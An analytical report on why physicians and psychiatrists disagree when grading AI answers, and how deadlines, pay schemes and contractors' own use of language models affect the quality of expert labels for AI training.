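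Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and conclude that most of it would remain however well developers designed the conversations. The practical effect could be larger than that figure suggests. If supplying the missing context brought the 28.0% down to 13.2%, physicians would split on about 31% fewer of these cases. The 3.4% and the 31% are compatible because physicians don't split on most cases even in the worst group, so knowing a case's group does little to predict whether they will split on it.

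It is less certain whether supplying context would have that effect. Borgohain and Mariathas do not report holding the criterion constant, and physicians disagreed most often (30.0%) on criteria about asking for context. If those criteria came up more often in conversations with missing context, they would explain some of the gap. Differences between criteria explain 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, so they could in principle account for the whole effect.

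The result for genuine uncertainty is also easy to read too much into, because HealthBench asked physicians to grade an answer rather than choose a treatment. Physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that the evidence is unsettled and that the answer should say so.

### Three psychiatrists with three standards

Jafari and colleagues collected answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to messages written as if by people with mental health problems. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes calibrating together and discussing practice examples. They then independently rated all 360 answers on eight factors, using five-point scales that described each level.

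The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087, for how clearly the AI states its limits, to 0.295, for active listening. Disagreement was high on answers about suicide and hallucinations, where ratings lay an average of 0.60 points from the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings, and on self-harm (0.57). It was lowest on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.46). This range is narrow for a five-point scale, and each category had only about 36 answers, but the gap between suicide and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder was unlikely to be due to chance.

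In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a coherent outlook. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone and was content if it couldn't. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which an AI can't know, and so wanted it to state that it was an AI and not a professional.

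This last demand produced the largest gap, 1.69 points. On the factor for stating limits, A's scores averaged 3.82 and C's averaged 2.13. C gave 92% of all answers a 2.

Most of the disagreement on this factor thus came from some psychiatrists scoring consistently higher than others. If the three had differed only by the constant gaps between their averages, their ratings would have been 0.69 points from the mean of the three, and the actual distance was about 0.77. C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so the 96% that Jafari and colleagues report for cases where A gave a 4 is barely higher. Constant gaps can also make Krippendorff's alpha negative. If three raters give every answer a 2, a 3 and a 4 respectively, alpha is about −0.5, although they never disagree about which answer is better. The alpha of −0.20 on this factor therefore need not mean, as Jafari and colleagues take it to, that when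 one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low.

The wording of the scale may have contributed to the gap in scores. A score of 2 meant "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a therapist, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. C applied the part about the disclaimer, and A applied the part about overstepping. Asking about each in a separate yes-or-no question might have removed much of the gap, though A and C would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters.

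The harm ratings do not fit the outlooks as well. Jafari and colleagues take C's high harm scores to mean that C considered the answers the most dangerous, but on their scale 5 means no foreseeable harm. C therefore rated the answers safer than A or B did, with an average of 4.73 for severity against 4.32 for A and 3.94 for B. C may instead have read the scale backwards, which would be an ordinary error.

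### What three raters can establish

Jafari and colleagues rightly call their result an existence proof that qualified psychiatrists can differ systematically even after calibration. With 360 answers from each psychiatrist, gaps as large as those between A and C are not due to chance.

Because each outlook belongs to only one person, the study can't show how common the outlooks are or whether they caused the ratings. C differs from A in training, experience and perhaps temperament as well as in philosophy. The interviews came after the ratings, and people tend to find reasons for what they have already done. Since nobody rated an answer twice, some of the disagreement may be occasion noise.

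Three raters also reveal little about any single answer. If 80% of psychiatrists would approve an answer, a panel of three will still split 48% of the time. If the profession is evenly divided, the panel will be unanimous 25% of the time. Distinguishing these cases takes a larger panel. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, 228 anaesthesiologists graded the health of the same 20 fictional patients before surgery. At least 70% agreed on a grade for five of the patients, but for seven others, fewer than 55% agreed on any grade.

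The Stanford group has since polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, and they split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness, according to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*. So the original three were probably not unusual in disagreeing. But the psychiatrists could have split evenly because they held firm views or because they were unsure and just picked an answer.

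### How both results can hold

The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. If 62% of HealthBench's variance is disagreement within cases, the other 38% comes from differences between the items rated. In the psychiatrists' study, the comparable share across all factors is 27%. The studies differ most in the form the disagreement takes.

| | HealthBench | Psychiatrists' study |
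|---|---|---|
| Question to the rater | Does the answer meet this criterion? | How good is the answer, from 1 to 5? |
| Standard | 34 criteria that physicians had agreed on | Eight broad qualities |
| Raters | 186, usually two per case | Three, all rating every answer |
| Differences in strictness | 2.4% of variance | Up to 1.69 points between averages |
| Variance from differences between the things rated | About 38% | About 27% |

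Raters have more to decide on an open scale, where each must judge what deserves a 3, than on a yes-or-no criterion. In *L2-Bench*, where practitioners used open scales, differences in raters' strictness accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance. In HealthBench, physicians also settled some questions of principle before marking began, when they agreed on the criteria. A physician who thinks every answer should carry a disclaimer can't act on that view if no criterion mentions disclaimers.

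The number of raters also matters, because one unusual rater supplies a third of the ratings in a panel of three but hardly affects the total among 186. A principled minority could in theory produce the 2.4% figure, if one physician in twenty passed 30 percentage points fewer answers than everyone else, but there is no sign of such a group. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying physicians, the split rate fell by only 0.06 points.

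The psychiatrists' low ICCs do not generalise to all mental health ratings or all open scales either. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters assessed how models replied to a user whose delusions were getting worse. Their ICC was 0.82 for how far the model had recognised the problem, on a scale with defined stages, but 0.37 for emotional support and 0.33 for how certain the model sounded. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters of answers about diabetic kidney disease had an ICC of 0.65 for accuracy and 0.55 for empathy. Raters tend to agree less about tone than about content, even when the same people rate the same answers.

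Missing context may also explain some of the disagreement in both studies. Expert B said of rating an answer that "I might imagine a different person than you do," and in HealthBench missing context was associated with more disagreement. Some of what looks like a clash of outlooks might disappear if the psychiatrists knew the user's age, history and support at home. A developer could test this by adding those details to half of the conversations and comparing the gaps between ratings in the two halves.

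### Averaging, adjudicating or keeping the disagreement

Jafari and colleagues object to averaging because the result may be nobody's opinion. For example, if psychiatrist A gives an answer a 4 for stating its limits and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3. Their scale defines a 3 as a partial disclaimer in an answer that is still mildly over-directive, which is not how either psychiatrist judged it.

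But C's view may be lost in training. Post-training mostly uses differences between answers to the same prompt, and a rater who gives nearly every answer a 2 creates almost no differences. The averaged scores would rank answers much as A and B do. Correcting for strictness would have the same effect, since it subtracts each rater's average. Both procedures discard the reason for C's low scores, which is that almost every answer lacked a sentence C considered essential.

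Keeping disagreement in the data can also benefit users. Jafari and colleagues note that frequent disclaimers may discourage people who have no other source of support, while too few may leave someone in crisis without proper help. Whoever combines the ratings chooses between these risks. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their outlook before they start, storing ratings by outlook, and treating strong disagreement as a reason for more cautious behaviour or human review. A crisis line could then use the outlook that suits its callers, but this is harder for a general chatbot because its developers don't know who will use it next.

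*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that developers should resolve disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions, which is noise, but record disagreement that comes from personal beliefs and experience, which is signal.

The argument for adjudication is that experts often disagree because one of them missed a sentence or didn't know a fact that the other did, as when one NeurIPS committee overlooked an incorrect proof. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion would help their psychiatrists, because they had already calibrated, longer discussion might only produce conformity, and there may be no correct answer. But the psychiatrists calibrated before rating and never discussed the answers they disagreed about. If A and C had done so, they might have noticed that they were applying different halves of the same sentence.

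Adjudication can also look more successful than it is. Philipp and colleagues asked for one more physician's rating on 2,770 answers whose correctness the first ratings had left unresolved, and this settled 91.6% of them. But an extra vote between correct and incorrect nearly always creates a majority, so the figure mainly shows that the extra physician rarely abstained.

Disagreement is hard to use as a warning sign because the same answers do not always provoke it. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of AI answers, both by rating each answer separately and by choosing between them. Two students judged each pair. The cases on which they strongly disagreed in one format overlapped by only about 25% with those in the other. The students were not professionals and had deliberately loose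 instructions, but a flag based on two people's ratings is likely to be unstable for experts too.

### Training on individual judgments

Methods that preserve disagreement start from a different idea of what a label measures. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write rater $i$'s own view of item $j$ as

$$\mu_{ij}=\mu_j+\delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the view that raters share and $\delta_{ij}$ is a stable personal departure from it. The label also reflects how ambiguous the item is, the rater's general tendencies, and passing lapses of attention. Dawid–Skene and majority voting try to recover one true label for each item and treat $\delta_{ij}$ as part of the error. The methods below try to keep it.

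The simplest approach is to train on the proportion of experts who approve an answer instead of the majority's verdict. If seven physicians in ten pass an answer, the target is 0.7. This approach is limited when few experts mark each answer, as in HealthBench, where 94% of cases have only two markers. Two physicians will split 18% of the time on an answer that 90% of their colleagues would pass, which gives a target of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

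Other methods have the reward model predict a whole distribution of scores for each answer. Suppose three psychiatrists give one answer scores of 3, 3 and 3, and another 5, 3 and 1. The averages are the same. A developer who knows the spread $\sigma$ as well as the mean $\mu$ can use a cautious reward such as

$$r=\mu-\lambda\sigma$$

where a larger $\lambda$ penalises disagreement more. The first answer then wins. For advice to a suicidal person this may be the right choice, but the same rule would also favour bland answers that offend nobody.

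A third approach models the raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe a classifier with a separate output for each annotator. They also describe reward models that infer a hidden context for each user, which outperformed existing approaches by 10% to 25%. In jury learning, which Jafari and colleagues recommend, the model predicts how individual annotators would judge an answer, and the developer decides whose verdicts to count. A developer might seat equal numbers of psychiatrists with each outlook, or give more seats to those who work with teenagers. This makes the trade-off between outlooks an explicit decision that others can inspect and criticise.

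All these methods need more ratings than usual. A model can learn C's standard only from many of C's ratings, and it can learn what C's outlook implies only from several psychiatrists who share it. Chew and colleagues propose a way to test for such groups. Raters judge whether each other's labels are acceptable, and a statistical model estimates how much of the variation comes from the items and how much from particular pairs of raters. Raters who all struggle with the same items probably share one standard, but if the same pairs keep endorsing each other's labels, the raters are divided into groups. Three psychiatrists form only three pairs, which is too few for this method.

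The methods also assume that $\delta_{ij}$ is stable over time. If a physician would have given the opposite mark the next day, a model of her judgment learns her lapses as well as her opinions.

### Showing the same physician the same answer twice

No physician in HealthBench and none of the psychiatrists marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how stable their judgments are. Borgohain and Mariathas name measuring this as the most important next step. Based on pathologists who re-read their slides, they guess that occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder in their own analysis. But occasion noise was roughly three-quarters of all noise among the pathologists, and applying that ratio to the 62% of variance within cases would put it at more than half of the remainder.

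A few small studies have tried the test on AI answers, with conflicting results. In *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions* (Smyth and Tsichlaki, 2026), an orthodontist re-rated 20 chatbot answers about jaw surgery after four weeks. For accuracy, kappa was 0.69 between the orthodontist's two sets of ratings and 0.81 between two raters on the full set of 60 answers. On two other scales, the orthodontist's self-agreement was slightly higher than the agreement between raters. Taken at face value, these results mean nearly all the disagreement between raters was occasion noise, but 20 answers are too few to rely on.

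In *Evaluation of ChatGPT Responses About Sexual Activity After Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Gencer, Arzu and colleagues, 2025), three surgeons rated 24 ChatGPT answers twice, three months apart. Each gave almost the same scores both times, but their average scores ranged from 4.33 to 4.88 out of 5, so the differences between them seem to have been stable. None of them scored any answer below 3, so the study is little evidence of whether they would be equally consistent about bad answers.

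Larger studies have examined other material. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 61 raters assessed the value of hospital pharmacists' interventions twice, two weeks apart. The intraclass correlation between raters' first and second assessments was 0.74 for clinical value, but agreement between raters was poor, which suggests lasting differences of opinion. In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, people who labelled the sentiment of sentences repeated only 77% to 80% of their own labels after a week, and more detailed instructions did not help.

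A proper test on AI answers would cost about $5,700 if physicians re-marked 400 answers, no more than having colleagues mark them. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed with a colleague on 22.5% of cases. If they also reversed 17% of their own marks, about three-quarters of the noise would be occasion noise, meaning inconsistency in the same physician's judgments, and a second look would be nearly as useful as a second expert. If they reversed only 4%, most of the disagreement would reflect settled differences of view, which methods that model individual raters could capture.

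Repeating the question can't distinguish a principle from a settled mistake, because both produce the same answer each time. To tell them apart, the physician also needs to see a colleague's reasons. Chew and colleagues analyse a dataset in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and wrote down why. Two months later, the annotators reviewed their own and each other's labels and reasons, with the names removed. Chew and colleagues estimate that a typical annotator had an 18% chance of departing from the consensus but only a 7% chance of later rejecting their own label. The 7% estimate is imprecise, with a range of 2% to 21%, but it suggests that annotators stood by many of their minority labels.

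The same procedure would suit expert contractors. A physician who approves of spacing out warfarin pills should change her mind once a colleague explains how the antibiotic affects the liver. Expert C, however, already knows why a colleague might leave out the disclaimer and would probably still want it included.

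## Experiments on speed, pay and the quality of expert judgment

A physician may grade the same answer differently on two days because she read it for ten minutes on one day and three on the other. How long she reads depends partly on the terms of her work, such as a time limit or a fee per task. Economists and medical researchers have tested how such terms affect judgment, but seldom with people who grade AI answers.

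### Paying for what is easy to count

A data company can see how many answers a contractor has graded but not how carefully she read them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a general model of this problem. A worker divides her attention between an activity that the employer can measure, such as speed, and one that the employer can't, such as care. Her pay is

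$$w=\beta+\alpha x$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed wage, $x$ is measured output and $\alpha$ is the rate per unit. Work tires her according to the total attention she gives it, however she divides it. The model also assumes that people will do a certain amount of work willingly, without extra reward.

If $\alpha$ is zero, she gains nothing by favouring speed or care and is willing to divide her attention as the employer asks. If $\alpha$ is above zero, only attention to speed earns her money, so she shifts all her attention to it. A fixed wage is therefore the best contract when the work is worthless without care, even though the employer can measure speed well.

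This all-or-nothing result depends on attention being perfectly interchangeable. In a more general version, the best rate is proportional to

$$B_m-B_u\,\frac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}}$$

$B_m$ is the value to the employer of a little more of the measured activity, and $B_u$ is the value of a little more of the unmeasured one. The fraction, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is how much of the unmeasured activity she gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. For a physician who reads every answer properly whatever she earns, the fraction is close to zero and paying by the task does no harm. For someone who skims when she is in a hurry, the best rate is lower and can be negative.

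Suppose a company pays a physician $15 per comparison, and her accuracy depends on how long she reads, as in the table below (the figures are invented). A label with accuracy $p$ carries $(2p-1)^2$ times as much information as a perfect one, by the earlier formula for random errors.

| Minutes per comparison | Accuracy | Physician's earnings per hour | Developer's cost for as much information as one perfect label |
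|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | $45 | $26 |
| 10 | 82% | $90 | $37 |
| 5 | 70% | $180 | $94 |
| 2.5 | 60% | $360 | $375 |

The physician doubles her earnings by reading for five minutes instead of ten, but the developer then pays two and a half times as much for the same information. An hourly wage of $90 removes her reason to rush. The developer's cost is then lowest when she reads for ten minutes, at $37, and rises to $47 at five minutes and $52 at twenty. But an hourly wage also gives her no reason to finish, and if the company responds by setting a throughput target, it puts her under time pressure again.

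Checking a sample of a contractor's work helps only if mistakes are expensive for her. Suppose the company checks one comparison in ten and five minutes of her time is worth $7.50. Reading for five minutes instead of ten makes her 12 percentage points more likely to be wrong, but only 1.2 points more likely to make a mistake that the company finds. The company would have to deduct $625 for each mistake it finds to make the extra five minutes worthwhile for her. No contractor would accept that on a task that pays $15, but losing all future work could easily cost her as much.

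Such checks also require someone to know the right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference comparisons often have no true label, and that the trained model's later performance is a delayed and noisy guide to any one annotator's effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies a bonus for annotators who do well on selected test questions, called golden questions. The error of a statistical test normally falls exponentially with the number of questions, $n$, but here it falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. Going from 100 questions to 400 would cut the remaining error by a little more than half. In experiments, the golden questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual checks that people are reading the instructions.

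### Radiologists at double speed

Evgeniya Sokolovskaya, the lead author of a pilot study on reading speed, discussed it in *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015). Five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, twice as fast. They had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed.

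The direction is believable, but the size is very uncertain. A standard calculation puts the increase anywhere between 3 and 30 percentage points, and even that treats the 120 readings as independent when they came from only five people. Major misses rose for four of the five. If speed made no difference, and each radiologist was equally likely to do better or worse, at least four of five would do worse 19% of the time. Sokolovskaya herself called for a larger study at several hospitals. Two critics of this literature, Muroff and Berlin, object that many of its papers generalise from a few radiologists and a limited number of scans, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*

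A retrospective study found no link between speed and errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports that radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes each on 27 CT scans with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on control scans. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. These radiologists didn't know anyone would study their speed, so the study avoids one possible bias in the pilot. But reading times varied so much that the CT figures don't rule out misread scans taking eight minutes less than controls on average. Difficult scans also take longer and are easier to misread, which could hide any harm from hurrying.

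The two studies also address different questions. A radiologist who reads a scan quickly because it is simple may miss nothing, but one who has to halve her usual time must skip something. A contractor with a strict time limit is more like the second radiologist. Her task is also similar to reading a scan, because she is looking for one dangerous sentence in a long answer that is mostly fine.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

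Much stronger evidence comes from the US Patent Office, which gives examiners 10% to 15% less time per application each time they move up a pay grade. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through nearly 1.2 million decisions. It compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so permanent differences between strict and lenient examiners don't affect the result. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners shouldn't receive better ones.

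| Pay grade | Hours per application on artificial intelligence | Change in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +7.7 | +3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +11.5 | +4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +14.8 | +6.6 |
| GS-13 with partial authority to sign | 25.3 | +16.8 | +8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +18.6 | +10.3 |

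(The hours are for one of the most complex fields. In the simplest they fall from 19.7 to 10.2, but the changes in grant rate are for all fields together.)

So the time per application falls by almost half, about the same reduction as in the radiology experiment, and the grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points. The office granted 68% of all applications in the sample. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that giving every examiner as many hours as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the grant rate by about 14 points, or 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports their estimate that doubling examination time would lower the rate by 19 points.

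As well as reducing the time allowed, the last two promotions in the table let examiners sign off some or all decisions alone, so lighter supervision might explain the higher grant rates there. But grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which did not formally change supervision, and then tended to fall as examiners spent years at the same grade. After eight years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was more than five points below its level when she arrived. Learning to work within the shorter time explains this pattern better than supervision that relaxes suddenly and then slowly tightens.

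A higher grant rate could still be accurate, so Frakes and Wasserman also looked at inventions for which the applicant had sought patents in Europe and Japan. Those offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. On average, 44% of the patents granted by American examiners also succeeded at both foreign offices, but the share was 7 percentage points lower for GS-14 examiners than for GS-7 examiners. The extra patents behind the higher grant rate were therefore weaker than the rest, though not necessarily invalid.

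Examiners cut back mainly on the objection that takes longest to make. To reject an invention as obvious, they often have to piece together several earlier documents. The share of rejections on this ground fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, while other kinds of rejection levelled out. Hurried experts will therefore tend to make the same errors, and collecting more labels can't fix errors they share. If a flaw takes ten minutes to find and every expert has five, they will all miss it. In the warfarin example, checking a claim about how the liver breaks down the drug may mean opening a reference book.

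The errors also leaned in one direction. American law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner can explain why it doesn't, so an examiner who runs out of time has to approve it. A rushed contractor would probably lean towards whichever verdict takes less work. She has a reason to pass an answer if the company asks for a written explanation only when she fails one, and a reason to fail it if the company pays only for questions that the current model gets wrong.

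Patent examiners are a better guide to expert contractors than most of the other people studied in these experiments, because they are professionals who read long technical documents under a quota that the patent office checks every two weeks. But they earn a salary and can spend many hours on one application, so their results are evidence about the effect of time limits but not of payment by the task. The percentages won't apply to someone who has ten minutes per answer.

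### Paying online raters more

Most of the experimental evidence on pay comes from people doing small tasks online. In two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such tasks, Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. They attribute this to anchoring, in which people who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no more motivated than those who were paid less.

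The form of payment did make a difference. Paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's concern about piece rates. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared volunteers with workers on several payment schemes in a difficult real-world task, and found that employers can use financial incentives to trade quality for speed.

Bonuses for quality have a mixed record. Some of the best results come from *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, an experiment by Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen. Workers in the control group averaged 2.08 correct answers. Two schemes raised this by almost half an answer, according to Boing Boing's summary, *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One was the "Bayesian Truth Serum", which ties pay to predictions of what other workers will answer, and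 the other punished disagreement. Purely social incentives had no measurable effect.

These schemes are attractive for expert work because they don't need an answer key, but they can reward shared mistakes. If most physicians wrongly believe that spacing out the warfarin pills makes the combination safe, a physician who knows better is penalized for disagreeing, which gives her a financial reason to answer as they do.

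*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, 2015) reports randomised experiments on when quality bonuses help, covering the task as well as the size and structure of the payment. The task should matter a great deal for experts, because a bonus can't make a tax lawyer competent in patent law, but it can persuade a physician to look up a drug interaction she would otherwise have guessed at.

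Paying professionals less could still lower the quality of the judgments developers get, because it may change who signs up. Experiments that vary pay among people who have already signed up can't measure this effect. An advertised rate of $180 an hour may attract better physicians than a rate of $37, even if no individual physician works more carefully for the higher rate.

### Bonuses and extra work when people check AI output

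Experiments that vary time or pay for people judging AI output are still rare, and those on professionals grading long answers are rarer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is the closest randomised trial of pay. The researchers showed 2,784 Americans on Prolific, another online work marketplace, ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers planted the errors and scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

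Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The bonus was small and hard to win, so for someone with an average chance it was worth 7.5 pence, or about 4% of the £1.95 fee. Beck and colleagues suggest that the participants may also have been trying their best already. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a large bonus would affect a tired contractor.

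Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit but only 31% of those that were wrong under the task's definitions of emissions, which supports this explanation. A bonus doesn't help someone who doesn't understand the rule, though it might do more for a physician who knows the rule but is in a hurry.

A small amount of extra work had a clearer effect than the bonus. Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. This made them reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer unnecessary corrections. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), although there was no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Like the patent examiners, participants leaned towards the verdict that took less work. In this trial, the drop in unnecessary corrections roughly offset the rise in missed errors, but it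 wouldn't if nearly all of the answers were bad, or if missing a dangerous answer were much worse than rejecting a good one.

Time spent on the task was hardly correlated with accuracy in the raw data, though slower participants did better after adjustment for attitudes to AI and other characteristics. Among lawyers, the relationship depended on the type of judgment. In the study by Yang and colleagues, attorneys chose the better quality level in 70.8% of comparisons when they took at least the median time and in 64.9% when they were faster. When they scored answers with rubrics, the figures were almost the same, at 54.4% and 53.7%.

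The six-point difference in the comparisons may be chance, since even the overall rate has a margin of error of nearly five points either way. If the difference is real, the formula for random errors implies that a comparison with 70.8% accuracy carries almost twice as much information as one with 64.9%, which could justify nearly twice the pay. But nobody assigned the attorneys their reading times, and those who took longer may have been more careful or had easier tasks.

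### Handing the task to a language model

Workers may finish a task fastest by letting a language model do it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of research papers. They used keystrokes and a classifier that recognises machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

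A second study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), repeated the test on Prolific in July 2023. Its classifier estimated the rate of language model use among 168 workers at 33% to 35%. To check the classifier, the researchers recorded whether workers had copied the text of the abstract, which they didn't need to do to write a summary themselves. The classifier flagged 55% of those who copied it and 9% of those who didn't.

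Three weeks later, the researchers tried to prevent the practice in an experiment with 720 workers. Without restrictions, the estimated rate of language model use was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when they told workers not to use one and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy. Asking workers afterwards was no substitute for detection, since only 11 of the 31 who had left strong evidence, such as pasted-in parts of the ChatGPT page or an impossibly short working time, admitted it.

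These rates don't transfer directly to expert contractors. The workers were summarising, which is laborious for people but easy for a language model, and they earned about £9 or £10 an hour. A physician who earns much more has more to lose if the company dismisses her. On the other hand, models have improved a lot since 2023, so they are more tempting to use and their output is probably harder to recognise. Grading also leaves less evidence than writing, because a contractor can have a model do the grading and then type a single letter.

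Using a model doesn't always make the work worse. Summaries that the classifier flagged as model-written kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, and telling workers not to use a model reduced the number of keywords even in summaries that looked human. But the flagged summaries were much more alike. That similarity is a problem for a developer who pays experts to correct a model's mistakes, because many contractors may submit the same machine errors as their own opinions.

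Measuring agreement won't reveal the loss of accuracy when contractors copy a less accurate language model. Suppose experts who work alone are right on 82% of comparisons and make independent errors, so that any two agree on about 70%. If a third of them instead copy one language model, which is right 75% of the time and errs independently of the experts, average accuracy falls to 80%. But agreement rises to 72%, because two contractors who copy the same model always agree.

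## What contractors report about deadlines, pay and shortcuts

The experiments on speed and pay matter for AI training only if data companies hurry their experts. Contractors sign strict confidentiality agreements, so most of what outsiders know about this comes from people who spoke to journalists, union researchers or lawyers, usually anonymously.

### Less time for the same task

Nearly all of the 30-odd workers Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, the requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Many of his examples come from Mercor. Katya, a pseudonym for a former freelance journalist, enjoyed her first project there, writing prompts, ideal answers and checklists. A later project involved nearly the same work, but she also had to find prompts that the model would fail, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less.

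A retail expert was trying to find requests for business dashboards that a model would fail at. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half, a cut of 56%. Patent examiners face a slightly smaller cut between the lowest and highest pay grades, spread over a career.

Mercor's contractors install a program called Insightful, which tracks their working time to the second. The company can deduct time the program classifies as unproductive, and anyone who stops typing for a few minutes gets a message asking whether they were working. This is a poor fit for grading, because experts don't type while they are carefully reading a long answer.

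Chris, who used to draft episodes of an unscripted television show, saw colleagues admit on Slack that they had taken too long on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. He began turning off Insightful, the time-tracking software, while he read the instructions. When he passed the target time, he turned it off again and finished the task unpaid.

Unpaid work like this may protect quality for a while, since Chris still took the time he needed. But it makes the company's records misleading. If a task takes five hours and contractors log three and a half, a manager will conclude that the shorter target is realistic. Meanwhile, the contractors are paid 30% less for their time, and those with better options will probably leave first.

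The best-documented pay cut affected about 5,000 people doing non-expert work, tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project and invited them to an identical one at $16. The new project had no team leads, and Mercor had removed the help channels and direct messages. Thousands of people then had nobody to ask what an instruction meant, and people left to interpret instructions on their own will reach different answers.

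### Why stop-start orders shorten deadlines

People across the industry described the same cycle to Dzieza. A developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. Work stops while the developer trains on the first batch and looks at the results. The developer then asks for something slightly different, and the new instructions make each task take longer than the vendor assumed when it quoted a price.

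Suppose a vendor charges $550 per task, expecting it to take five hours at $90 an hour. It pays the expert $450 and keeps $100. If the new instructions raise the time to seven hours, the expert costs $630 and the vendor loses $80 on every task. To restore its margin without raising the price, it has to bring the time back to five hours or cut the rate to $64 an hour. (The figures are invented.)

Raising prices is risky for vendors because only about half a dozen developers buy this data in bulk, and they can switch to another vendor. A senior employee of one data company told Dzieza that vendors get little notice themselves, sometimes because the developer doesn't yet know what data it needs and sometimes because it is looking for a better deal.

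Vendors therefore keep more contractors on call than they need, which costs them almost nothing because they don't pay people to wait. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 job advertisements from another platform, Mindrift, between mid-March and mid-July 2025. Many people at the company said they had waited weeks or months for a task after joining.

Katya described colleagues jumping on new tasks "like piranhas" while a bar on the screen showed how few were left. Fast workers complete more of a shared queue, even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose half of the contractors take ten minutes per comparison and are right 82% of the time, while the other half take five minutes and are right 70% of the time. The faster half will complete two-thirds of the comparisons, so only 74% of the labels will be right, although the contractors' average accuracy is 76%.

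Each change of subject also brings in people who have never used the project's guidelines. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, argues that every new field needs its own feedback process and that the range of expertise required grows as models improve. This is good for vendors' sales, but it means contractors often stop just as they have learned to apply the standard.

Better models also make some tasks slower. A linguist who had been submitting three or four rubrics a week was lucky to complete one by late 2025, because the model could now answer almost anything he asked. An expert in his position with a deadline will be tempted to accept doubtful failures, such as those where the question is ambiguous or the reference answer might be wrong. Selecting questions that models fail already raises the share with wrong reference answers, even when experts are careful, and a deadline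 would make this worse.

### Complaints from lower-paid raters

AWU-CWA, a union that represents Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour, so most respondents were not expert contractors. But some had doctorates, and their employers included Scale AI and Mercor.

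Among the respondents, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week.

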